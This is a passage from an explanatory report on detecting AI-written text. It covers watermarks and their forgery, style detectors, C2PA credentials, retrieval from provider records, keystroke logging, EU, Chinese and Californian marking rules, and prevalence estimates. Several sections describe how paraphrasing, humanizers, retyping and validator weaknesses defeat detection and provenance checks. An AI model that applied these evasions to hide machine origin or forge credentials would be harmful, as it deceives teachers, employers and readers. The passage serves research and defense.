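Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that outsiders can forge the watermarks of some published schemes, though Search Engine Journal notes that they did not test Claude's. A forged watermark could make it look as if a chatbot wrote a journalist's own article. Claude's watermark contains no information about users, so it could not connect the journalist to a particular account or conversation. But an employer who treats any watermark as proof of machine writing might still conclude that the journalist used a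 chatbot.

The danger is greater if a provider puts a customer's identity into the mark. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) warns that someone could then use a forgery to impersonate and incriminate that customer. For example, a threatening letter might appear to come from the account of a customer who didn't write it. Saved drafts, which could help her show that she wrote her own work, would not help her here. She would need the provider to compare the mark with its records, and outsiders generally cannot run a provider's detector without the provider's approval.

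The same paper found that every forgery method that learns a watermarking scheme from examples leaves traces, and it developed statistical tests to detect them. An investigator could run such a test before relying on a watermark. Because watermarks can be forged, people who did use a model can also claim that a genuine watermark is fake.

### Watermarks and style on the same texts

The table compares a watermark check with a style detector, assuming that the texts are long enough for both.

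| Text | Watermark check | Style detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited essay from a marked model | Usually positive | Usually flags it |
| Essay from an open-weight model run without a mark | No signal | Can flag it |
| Human essay that a marked model translated | Usually positive | Results vary |
| Human essay in which a marked model fixed a few errors | Usually no signal | Depends on the detector and the changes |
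| Marked essay that an unmarked humanizer rewrote | Little or no signal | Often misses it, but retraining can help |
| Human essay that resembles a model's style | Rarely positive | Higher risk of a false flag |

A watermark is useful only if the provider marks the text and then makes a check available. A style detector needs neither step, so it can examine text from a model whose developer refuses to take part or no longer exists. Checking for watermarks from several providers also requires several tests, each of which adds false positives.

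When a provider releases a new model with a different style, the watermark check still works as long as the model uses the same scheme and key. A style detector may first need examples of the new model's output. But if a humanizer removes the watermark by rewriting the text, the watermark can't be recovered, while a style detector may still identify the text as AI-written after retraining.

The clearest advantage of watermarks is their false positive rate. In an example from Puccetti's study, 72 of a text's 100 tokens are green, where chance would give about 50. An unmarked text would reach 72 about 5 times in a million, and calculating this doesn't require a collection of human essays. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published in December 2026, describes a detector that calculates a cautious upper limit on this probability for each text. It detected 91 to 95 percent of marked texts at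 a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, a school checking 900 unmarked essays would expect about one false positive, compared with nine at OpenAI's target of 1 percent.

A style detector's false-positive rate has to come from tests on human writing, and it may not hold for people who weren't tested. Li Chen and Kim, who designed a watermark of their own, note that the error rates of style detectors vary with writing style, topic and length. The numbers a watermark key assigns to words don't depend on whether the author is a theologian or a learner of English, so no group of writers should face a higher risk of a false match, as long as the checker handles repeated phrases properly.

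This also makes a watermark a useful second test after a style detector flags an essay. Two style detectors may wrongly flag the same student for the same formal prose, but a false positive on a watermark test comes from a chance match with the key. If each test has a false positive rate of 1 percent, both should wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 unmarked human essays. That low rate doesn't protect the student with the Polish essay, because both tests may correctly detect that a model chose her English words.

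## Signed credentials, stored outputs and writing records

The student with the Polish essay could best defend herself with evidence outside the English text, such as her Polish drafts or a record of the conversation in which Claude translated them. This evidence doesn't depend on word choice, and neither do signed credentials or a provider's stored copies of its model's output.

### Hashes and signatures

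A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash is very strong evidence that a file has not changed.

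Anyone can alter a file and compute a new hash, so a hash alone doesn't show where the file came from. A digital signature links the file to the holder of a private key, who uses that key to compute the signature from the hash. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and producing a valid one without the private key should be infeasible. A certificate, signed by a trusted organisation, links the public key to a name.

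In December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect RSA, ECDSA or EdDSA, the signature methods behind Content Credentials.

### How a file gets its history

An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), publishes the standard for Content Credentials. The signed record attached to a file is its manifest. Suppose an AI tool creates a PDF report on rainfall, and an employee later corrects a figure in an editor that supports the standard. Under C2PA's specification, this works roughly as follows:

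1. The AI tool writes several statements about the file, such as when a model generated it. One statement contains a hash of the content.
2. The tool lists these statements in a claim and signs the claim with its company's private key. It then embeds the statements, claim and signature in the PDF as a manifest.
3. When the employee saves the correction, the editor adds a second manifest. This one records the edit, refers to the first manifest and contains a hash of the corrected content. The editor signs it with its own company's key.
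4. A reader opens the PDF in a checking program, or validator. It checks the signature and whether the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts. It then computes the hash of the PDF and compares it with the hash in the latest manifest.

The hash leaves out the part of the file that holds the manifest, because adding the manifest would otherwise change the hash.

The validator can compare only the latest manifest with the content, because the original version is gone. The reader relies on the editor's record for everything that happened in between. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that checking a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. If the employee had also typed in three paragraphs from a chatbot and the editor had recorded only "edited", the PDF would still pass every check.

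A valid signature doesn't show that the content is true either. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write that trust in the content depends on how much the reader trusts the signer. The signer is often the company that makes the camera or software, not the person who used it. For example, Claude attaches a signed label to supported files, but Anthropic warns that someone else may have written a labelled file and Claude may only have converted it. Similarly, a word processor's signature could show that a document hasn't changed since the program saved it, but not that the person at the keyboard composed it.

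### Failures in existing validators

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) independently analyzed the security of the standard in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. They found that the cryptography was sound but badly applied in the specification. Their examples are images, but a signed document would depend on the same certificates and validators.

A photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, an Adobe validator still reported the signature as valid, while another validator reported it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The specification makes checking for revocation optional, partly for privacy reasons.

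Researchers also replaced the timestamp on a signed image without the validators detecting the change. This would matter to a writer who relies on a timestamp to prove that a text existed before a certain date.

Old credentials can also stop working. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Under C2PA's specification, validators can check a signature indefinitely only if it has a trusted timestamp, which is optional. A university that wanted to check a thesis ten years after submission would need to plan for this.

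Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Version 2.3 includes some of their suggestions, but they say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

### Why prose loses its credentials

People usually share a photograph as a file, but they often copy text out of its file. If someone copies a paragraph from the rainfall report into an email, the manifest stays in the PDF. Images lose their credentials too, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes and screenshots among the causes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats a manifest as evidence when it is present and draws no conclusion when it is absent.

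Young and colleagues write that signed metadata works only for text in formats that support it, such as Office documents and PDFs. C2PA has tried to extend it to other text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a free software library, covers three methods from version 2.4 of the C2PA specification. A web page can hold the manifest, or a link to it, in its HTML. Source code and similar files can hold it in a comment. Plain text has no such place, so the software writes the manifest in invisible characters.

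*Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) explains how the last method works. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 invisible "variation selectors", which normally choose between two forms of the character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so C2PA assigns one selector to each value and writes each byte of the manifest as a selector. A 5,000-byte manifest would add 5,000 invisible characters, about as many as the visible characters in an 800-word essay.

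In their document for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley object that the method uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules for them. They concede that it is unlikely to disturb searching or display. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another software library, the specification reserves the method for cases where no other is feasible.

Encypher says that the invisible characters survive copying and pasting, but gives no test results. The manifest comes at the end of the text, and its hash covers all the visible text.

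| What happens to the text | What happens to the manifest |
| --- | --- |
| Someone copies all of it into a program that keeps invisible characters | It survives and the hash matches |
| A program stores "é" in a different but equivalent way | It survives and the hash matches |
| Someone copies only the first half | It stays behind |
| Someone copies only the last paragraph | It may come along, but the hash doesn't match |
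| An editor corrects a comma | It survives, but the hash doesn't match |
| A blog turns straight quotation marks into curly ones | It survives, but the hash doesn't match |
| A program removes invisible characters | It disappears |
| Someone retypes the text | It stays behind |

Ordinary publishing usually involves at least one of the changes that break the match. A newspaper can avoid this by signing each article after the last edit and putting the manifest in the web page. Readers could then confirm that the article came from the newspaper and hadn't been altered since. This helps honest publishers prove which articles are theirs, but does little to identify machine text from people who want to hide its origin.

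Under C2PA's guidance, developers can also store manifests in a database separate from the text, which is useful for formats that can't hold a manifest. Software can search such a database with a fingerprint, a code computed from the content that stays similar when the content changes slightly. Someone has to maintain the database and decide how close a match must be.

### Searching a provider's records

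A provider can also store everything its model writes and check whether a submitted text resembles any of it. Krishna, Song and colleagues tested this approach, called retrieval, in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). Comparing hashes would find exact copies but miss a text with one changed comma, so they needed a comparison that tolerates rewording.

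The researchers tried two ways of comparing a submitted text with the stored outputs. In the first, a neural network turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The second, BM25, is an older search method that looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. With either method, the provider finds the stored text closest to the submitted one and reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold.

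In one experiment, Krishna and colleagues built a database of 3,000 answers that a model had written to questions, then used a program to paraphrase the answers, changing much of the wording and the order of the sentences. They set the matching threshold so that 1 percent of human answers to the same questions would match by mistake. For GPT-3.5, BM25 and the comparison by meaning both found all the unaltered answers. BM25 also found 96 percent of the heavily paraphrased ones, and the comparison by meaning found 85 percent. With GPT-2, they could also test a green-list watermark, which caught 56 percent of the paraphrased answers, while BM25 caught 98 percent.

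Matching words surprisingly worked better than matching meaning, even though the paraphraser was supposed to change the words. Perhaps it kept most names and technical terms, which are rare words that BM25 weights heavily. If so, BM25 would fail on a translation, but matching meaning might still work if the network used for it handled both languages.

Retrieval also avoids the total-variation bound, because a model's answer would match the stored copy even if the model wrote exactly like a person. But repeated paraphrasing weakens retrieval. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a result in which five rounds of paraphrasing reduced retrieval's detection accuracy by 75 percent.

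### False matches, storage and privacy

The more texts a provider stores, the more likely one of them is to resemble a human text by accident. Suppose the chance of an accidental match with any one stored text is one in 100 million. With a million stored texts, about 1 percent of human texts would match at least one of them. With 15 million, about 14 percent would. To keep the false positive rate at 1 percent, the provider has to require a closer match, and so misses more paraphrases.

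Krishna and colleagues measured this effect with machine-written passages in the style of books and of Wikipedia. As the database grew from 1 million to 15 million texts, the share of paraphrases detected at a 1 percent false positive rate fell from 98.3 to 97.3 percent for the book passages and from 90.0 to 80.4 percent for the Wikipedia ones. The fall is modest, but they say a popular service may answer millions of requests a day, and at that rate its database would pass 15 million texts within days or weeks.

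School essays may be a particularly hard case. If a thousand students ask a chatbot about the same chapter of a novel, the database will contain most of the points an honest student could make. The experiments included human answers to the same questions, but the databases held only a few machine answers to each question. Short texts are difficult too. BM25 found less than a quarter of paraphrases when searching with only 20 tokens, and its results levelled off at about 50 tokens.

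Storage is a smaller problem. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues estimated that storing ChatGPT's output would take 5 terabytes a month, about the capacity of a portable hard disk, and that a search would take about two minutes on a laptop. Current services produce far more text, but a company that can afford to run the models can probably afford to store their output.

The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. The provider has to keep text that users may want it to delete, including medical questions and drafts of personal letters. Even a search that returns only yes or no can reveal private information. A manager who suspected that an employee had asked a chatbot for help with a complaint could submit likely wordings and see whether any matched. Storing fingerprints instead of the text would limit the damage from a leak but wouldn't prevent such guessing. Restricting who can run searches would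 help more.

An early draft of the EU's code of practice nevertheless accepted fingerprints or logs as a fallback for text, as Fishley (2026) reports in *Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content*. Young and colleagues consider fingerprints too unreliable for high-confidence results and costly at scale, though useful for manual investigations. They were assessing images, audio and video, so their judgment may not apply to text.

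Only the provider can search its records, and it has none for open-weight models that people run themselves. The 2023 survey suggests that parties to a court case could request access. This may be a better use of the records than a public search service, because a court can ask about one account and one document. If the provider also keeps users' requests, the records for the Polish essay would contain the full Polish text that the student submitted for translation, which a watermark could not reveal, but they would not show who wrote that text.

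### Retyping a model's answer

Writers can also keep their own records. Google Docs and similar programs save earlier versions of a document and the times of changes. Grammarly Authorship, a feature of the writing assistant Grammarly, labels text as typed, pasted or AI-generated and lets the writer share a replay of the writing process.

If a student gets an essay from a chatbot on her phone and types it into her laptop, Grammarly Authorship will correctly label the text as typed. The document's history will contain no pasted text, and any credential attached to the original answer will stay on the phone. But retyping doesn't change the words, so a watermark check, a style detector or a search of the provider's records will work as well as it would on the original answer.

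A retyped essay may still leave an odd editing history, because it tends to grow steadily from the first sentence to the last, while people who compose at the keyboard usually delete sentences, move paragraphs and return to the introduction. But a student who types up a handwritten draft leaves much the same history as one who copies a model's essay from a phone. A teacher could reasonably ask either student about the history, and the honest one might be able to produce the handwritten pages. Extensive revision doesn't prove authorship either, because a student can revise a model's essay after typing it in.

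Keystroke records add the exact timing of each key press. They can confirm that a person typed a text but not that the person composed it, as Condrey (2026) argues in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*. Condrey is more optimistic in a later paper, *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026), reasoning that people who compose slow down where the content is complex, while people who copy have less reason to. The rank correlation between complexity and the time between key presses was 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying.

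On data from 4,971 writers, a simple classifier using seven timing features distinguished composing from copying with an AUROC of 0.83, which is well above guessing but too low to support accusations. If the scores for composing and copying are normally distributed with equal spread, a test that wrongly flags 5 percent of honest writers would catch about 38 percent of copiers. Among 1,000 essays, 100 of them retyped, it would flag about 38 retyped essays and 45 honest ones. Condrey works for Writerslogic, a company with an interest in such methods, and the result needs independent confirmation.

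All these records involve surveillance. A full draft history can expose abandoned opinions, private notes and the hours at which someone works. Typing rhythm is biometric data, because it can help identify a person. To limit this exposure, Condrey's system records only the timing of keystrokes, rounded to 5 milliseconds, and not the text. People who dictate or use assistive software leave unusual records, so a test based on ordinary typing may treat them unfairly. Making the records voluntary helps only if students who decline to provide them don't come under suspicion for declining.

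Supervised writing makes it hard to retype a model's answer because students write without access to the model. A student who writes by hand in an exam room, or on a computer without internet access, can copy an answer only if she has memorised one or hidden a device. The supervisor also doesn't need to store every keystroke. But supervision works only for short pieces, and it measures how well someone writes under time pressure. Supervising a longer project at home would require days of video and screen recording, and a camera pointed at the student could still miss a phone beside the laptop.

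An identity credential is a signed statement by an issuer, such as a university, that a key belongs to a particular person. An earlier version of C2PA's specification allowed people's credentials to be included in a manifest. A journalist could use one to show that an article under her name came from her, but an author who needs anonymity could not safely sign with a credential that reveals a name. If the student signs her retyped essay with a university credential, the signature will be valid. She will find it hard to deny later that she submitted it, but the university will know no more about who composed it.

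## What the law requires and what companies have deployed

In most countries, companies can choose whether to mark the text their models write. The European Union has required this since 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of its AI Act began to apply. Companies that supply AI systems, called providers, must mark output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Organisations and people who use those systems professionally, called deployers, must tell readers when certain published texts are AI-generated.

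### The duty to mark text

Article 50(2) requires machine-readable marks and a way to detect them. The techniques used must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but the law sets no minimum detection rate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list watermarks, metadata, logs and fingerprints as possible techniques, and state that a mark with no means of detection does not comply. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

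The main dates come from three different documents.

| Date | What applies | Where the date comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 August 2026 | Marking for new systems, and labels on certain published texts | The AI Act |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking for systems already on the market before 2 August | A 2026 amendment to the Act |
| 2 February 2027 | A common way to reach different companies' watermark detectors | A voluntary Code of Practice |

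Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

The European Commission interprets the duty as protecting people who might mistake machine text for human text. It therefore excludes text that only machines process, such as messages between AI agents. It also excludes source code, including comments that are an integral part of it, and short outputs such as single words, image captions and interface labels. A separate exception covers editing that doesn't substantially change a text, such as grammar correction, light polishing and translation. Summaries need a mark, as do paraphrases that change a text's style, structure and meaning.

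The guidelines don't require the watermark in Claude's translation of the Polish essay, because the Commission's test is whether the meaning changed, and the translation kept it. The watermark is there because Claude chose the wording.

Many humanizers probably have to mark their output. Those that use a language model are AI systems that alter text, and under the guidelines the exception doesn't cover editing that materially affects a text's style. A company that sells a tool for hiding machine text is unlikely to mark the tool's output unless an authority forces it to.

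### The duty to label published text

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. Readers must be able to see the label without special software. The table adapts some of the Commission's examples.

| Text | Label required? |
| --- | --- |
| AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, published unchecked | Yes |
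| The same summary after an editor has checked the facts and the newspaper takes responsibility | No |
| Self-published AI-written book on climate change that no competent person reviewed | Yes |
| AI-written fantasy novel | No |
| News summary that a chatbot gives only to the user who asked for it | No |
| Student's AI-written homework | No |

A deployer can leave out the label only if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must examine the substance and include at least a fact check. A spelling check or approval without reading is not enough. If a model makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

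A newspaper can therefore leave the label off an article that a model wrote entirely, if an editor has checked it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. So a missing label doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The horror novel that Hachette withdrew would presumably need no label either, even if a model wrote it, because it is fiction.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The law uses general terms, so providers have to work out what counts as robust or reliable. A Code of Practice, published in June 2026, turns these terms into specific steps. Six independent experts drafted it, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), and signing it is voluntary. Companies that don't sign have to show in another way that they comply with the law, and the guidelines expect them to compare their own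 measures with the Code's, so in practice it is the standard for them too.

For text in a format that can hold metadata, such as a PDF or a Word document, the Code requires both signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. The Code exempts "very short text" from watermarking but requires a watermark in free-form text of more than 200 tokens. It acknowledges that the watermark may be less reliable there than in long documents. OpenAI's tests showed that a watermark in text near that length can go undetected even if the text is unedited.

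The law seems to apply to a chatbot's reply of 120 words, because that is much longer than the captions and labels that the guidelines exclude. But the reply is below the Code's threshold, so a provider can leave it unmarked and still follow the Code. That might not satisfy a court, since under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law.

An early draft accepted stored records or fingerprints as a fallback for text. In the final version they are optional and not sufficient alone. A provider that keeps such records must limit them to its model's output and let users control how long it keeps them. The records would therefore not include the Polish text the student submitted for translation.

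The Code also makes style detectors optional because the drafters did not consider them mature enough to meet the law's requirements. Signatories must test their marks against ordinary changes, including paraphrasing and translation into another language and back, but the Code sets no passing threshold.

Detection must be free, except that providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. The public must normally have access to detection for any content it may see. But for watermarks in free-form text, a provider may restrict access to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, because unreliable results could mislead people. The restriction is supposed to end once detection improves.

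This exception fits poorly with the guidelines, which require providers to make detection available to anyone who may encounter the content. But the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the Code as adequate, so providers that restrict their detectors in this way probably face little legal risk for now.

### Text under Chinese and Californian law

China's labelling rules cover text more directly. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require a visible notice for text from services such as chatbots and writing assistants. The notice can appear in the text or beside it on the screen. Providers must also put a hidden label in file metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them, so someone who copies only the words of an answer can end up with a copy that has neither required label.

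A provider may also supply text without the visible notice if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell readers whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. The Chinese system therefore relies more than the European one on users and platforms to tell readers which content is AI-generated.

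California's AI Transparency Act does not require any mark on text. It requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool and embed hidden disclosures, but both duties cover only images, video and audio. A 2025 amendment postponed the law's start to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rules.

### Which companies mark text

Before any of these laws applied, OpenAI had a text watermark but chose not to release it. In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* described a *Wall Street Journal* report that the watermark and its detector had been ready for about a year. The company was divided over releasing them, partly because some users had said they would use ChatGPT less. The watermark was separate from the text classifier that OpenAI withdrew in 2023, which tried to recognise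 machine text by its style.

A company risks losing users who want to hide their use of AI if it marks its text and its rivals don't. A law that applies to every provider reduces that risk, but only in its jurisdiction. This may help explain why OpenAI limited its new watermark to the EU, although the company says it wants to learn from real use first.

In early September 2026, OpenAI's *EU AI Act* guidance for customers still listed watermarks only for images and audio. On 5 October, the company announced text marking in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which describes the technology as early and significantly limited. The table compares OpenAI's plan with what Google and Anthropic do.

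| Company | Text that carries a watermark | Who can check text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Gemini app since 2024, and now most of its AI text | Journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waiting list from 2025 |
| Anthropic | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, in stages from October 2026; elsewhere only if a developer turns it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

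Google was already applying SynthID to most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video when Information Age published *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. OpenAI reports that its own watermark, textGrain, did at least as well as the alternatives it tested, including SynthID, but Rijo notes that OpenAI gives no figures for the comparison.

Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Its current list of supported models runs from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, and most of them also mark text when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A Claude user in Toronto therefore gets marked text because of a European law, while a ChatGPT user there may get unmarked text.

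Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can switch the watermark on in any country, but it is off by default and available only for some models. A company that sells its own chatbot in the EU is usually a provider itself, so it must either use OpenAI's watermark or mark its text another way.

By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the providers' section of the Code, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the European Commission. Signing commits a company to marking text but doesn't show that it has started. Mistral provided further evidence in December, when it described its own watermark detector. Microsoft's cloud service delivers marked text from Claude, and OpenAI is working with its cloud partners to do the same for its models.

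DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the main Chinese developers of open-weight models, are not on the list, and neither is xAI. The law still applies to any chatbot they offer in the EU. But it does not count a downloadable model by itself as an AI system, so the developer has no duty to mark the model's output. The European Commission encourages but does not require developers to build marks into such models. A company that turns such a model into a product for the EU market has the duty to mark its output.

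### What a reader can do with an unknown text

Because each provider has its own key, Anthropic's detector can't find a mark from Gemini or ChatGPT. A reader who doesn't know where a text came from would have to ask each company in turn.

Suppose that among the machine-written essays at a European school, 50 percent come from ChatGPT, 20 percent from Gemini, 15 percent from Claude and 15 percent from models that don't mark their text. Each company's detector finds 95 percent of its own marked essays and wrongly flags 1 percent of all others. If the school can use only the Claude detector and it finds no mark, the odds that an essay is machine-written fall by a factor of less than 1.2. If the school can use all three detectors and none finds a mark, the odds fall by a factor of about 5. However, using all three would wrongly flag about 3 percent of human-written essays.

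Edited essays would make both negative results weaker. So would essays from outside the EU, where ChatGPT doesn't mark its text by default.

Most readers can't run any of these tests. A university can apply to Anthropic as an educational organisation, but a student it accuses cannot, and neither can a customer who suspects that a consultant's report came from a chatbot. Files and other media are easier to check. Anyone can use a free tool to check a file for Claude's Content Credentials, and OpenAI has a public tool for its images and audio.

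OpenAI justifies restricting access to text detectors by citing missed watermarks and false positives, which an untrained user could easily misread. Open access would also let humanizer companies test their output until the watermark disappeared, as they can already do with public style detectors. But restricted access makes errors harder to find. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* points out that only the provider with the secret key can run the test, so nobody can independently confirm the result.

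The Code partly addresses this problem by letting a user with access request a signed copy of a result, with a timestamp and a hash of the text. The copy proves what the detector reported about that text on that day, so a university could not later misquote the result, but it doesn't prove that the result was correct.

From February 2027, signatories' detectors should also be easier to find. The Code lets companies choose between several methods:

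- a common interface that sends a text to the relevant detectors
- a publicly readable signal in the content that identifies the right detector
- a shared detector run by a group of companies
- another method that achieves a comparable result

With these methods, an approved user wouldn't have to check with each company separately, but the methods don't require companies to open restricted text detectors to the public. Someone without permission might learn only which company to ask. Companies that haven't signed don't have to meet the February date, though the law's broader interoperability requirement still applies to them.

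A text may also outlast the detector needed to check it. When signatories to the Code replace a detector, the new one must still recognise their old marks. If a company that built its own detector stops offering one altogether, even because it is shutting down, it must give the detector to the authorities. A regulator could then still check an old text, but the Code would give other readers no right to do so.

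## Estimating how much published text is machine-written

A university that can't tell whether a particular essay is machine-written may still be able to estimate the machine-written share of 10,000 essays. Suppose a word appears in 1 percent of human essays and 5 percent of machine-written ones, and 200 of the 10,000 essays contain it. If 2,500 of the essays are machine-written, about 125 of those and about 75 of the 7,500 human essays will contain the word, for a total of 200. The best estimate is therefore 25 percent.

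The word would be a very poor basis for accusing any student, because people wrote 75 of the 200 essays that contain it, and 2,375 machine-written essays don't contain it. But an estimate for the whole collection requires only the number of such errors, not which students they affect.

Chance could move this estimate by about 7 percentage points either way. With a million essays, the margin would shrink to 0.7 points, but collecting more essays would not correct or expose a wrong assumption. If people actually use the word in 1.2 percent of their essays, for example, the true share is 21 percent.

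### The mixture method

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied this idea to all adjectives at once. They studied peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess papers submitted to a journal or conference. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect human reviews. They used those from the 2018–2022 editions of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, all written before ChatGPT.
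2. Have a language model review papers, following the same instructions that human reviewers received.
3. For each adjective, calculate what share of the human sentences and what share of the model's sentences contain it.
4. Find the blend of human and model sentences that best fits a new set of reviews.

The third step gives every sentence two probabilities. *P* is its probability if a person wrote it, and *Q* its probability if a model did. To get *P*, they multiply together the human share for each adjective in the sentence and one minus the human share for each adjective that is absent. *Q* uses the model's shares. The estimate is the value of α, the model's share of the sentences, that maximises:

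sum over all sentences of log[(1 − α) × *P* + α × *Q*]

For a single word, this gives the same answer as the essay example. No value of α exactly matches the counts of hundreds of adjectives at once, so the estimate is the value that makes the whole collection most probable.

Multiplying the shares assumes that adjectives occur independently of each other, which they do not. Liang and colleagues therefore tested the method on older reviews mixed with known amounts of model text, from 0 to 25 percent. The estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. The best of the detectors they compared, which judged texts one at a time, was off by up to 11.2 points.

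"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimated that models had generated or substantially changed 10.6 percent of the sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024. Estimates for three other AI conferences in 2023 ranged from 6.5 to 16.9 percent, while reviews for the Nature group's journals showed no clear increase. Correcting typos and grammar with ChatGPT barely affected the estimate. But if a reviewer wrote bullet points and a model expanded them into a review, the method counted the result as model text, so it cannot distinguish that reviewer from one who had a model write the review without reading the paper.

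The estimate also depends heavily on how researchers produce the model text in the second step. Suppose students use different prompts from the researchers, and the word in the essay example appears in only 3 percent of the machine-written essays they hand in. The estimate for the same 200 essays would then be 50 percent machine-written instead of 25. This problem arises in practice. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two groups using mixture models on computer science abstracts from early 2024 got 35 and 18 percent.

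### Correcting a detector's count

Researchers can also run a detector on every text and count the flags. The flagged share includes some human texts and leaves out some machine texts, so it needs a correction of the same form as Holzwarth and colleagues' formula for words:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The table shows what this implies when a detector flags 12 percent of a collection and has a false positive rate of 1 percent.

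| True positive rate | Machine-written share |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 12% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 30% | 38% |

In the first row, the two kinds of error almost cancel out. Among 1,000 texts, the detector wrongly flags about 9 human ones and misses about 12 machine ones.

The relevant true positive rate is the detector's rate on published machine texts, including humanized ones. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged at most 4 percent of humanized machine abstracts. If a detector catches 90 percent of ordinary machine texts and 4 percent of humanized ones, its overall rate falls to 50 percent when slightly under half of the machine texts are humanized. A researcher who still used 90 percent would estimate that 12 percent of the published texts were machine-written, instead of 22 percent.

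Outdated error rates can also hide a trend. If the machine-written share rose from 12 to 22 percent while the true positive rate fell from 90 to 50 percent, the detector would flag 12 percent of texts throughout. A researcher still using the old rate would conclude that the share had not changed. The mixture method has the same weakness if its model text dates from 2023 and contains "delve" much more often than current output does.

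People who pick up the models' style push the estimate up, because their writing raises the false positive rate. This matters most when machine text is rare.

### Scientific papers

Holzwarth and colleagues give the highest estimate for scientific papers. They analysed 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025, using the refined version of the excess-vocabulary bound. They estimate that 77 percent of the papers from 2025, and 89 percent of those from December, contain some text that a model wrote or edited.

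One edited paragraph can be enough for a paper to count toward these figures, and the median paper has more than 5,000 words, so the figures don't mean that models wrote most of the text. When Holzwarth and colleagues took a random 255-word passage from each paper, their estimate for December 2025 fell from 89 to 40 percent. The estimate was 68 percent for passages from the discussion section and 32 percent for those from the methods section. Some edited passages may be too short to contain any of the telltale words, so the passage figures could be too low.

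Gray (2025) gives a much lower estimate in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, concluding that around 10 percent of papers from 2024, or slightly more, show signs of LLM use. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 52 percent for biomedicine in the same year. They also cite a 2026 study by Kyle Siler, which estimated 57 percent for 2025 by comparing how often papers from several publishers used marker words before and after ChatGPT.

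Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Many of the low figures for 2024 are minimums because they are based only on the excess use of certain words. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the mixture method to 1.12 million papers and preprints. For September 2024, they estimated 23 percent for computer science abstracts and 9 percent for abstracts in the Nature group's journals, but this method largely ignores light editing.

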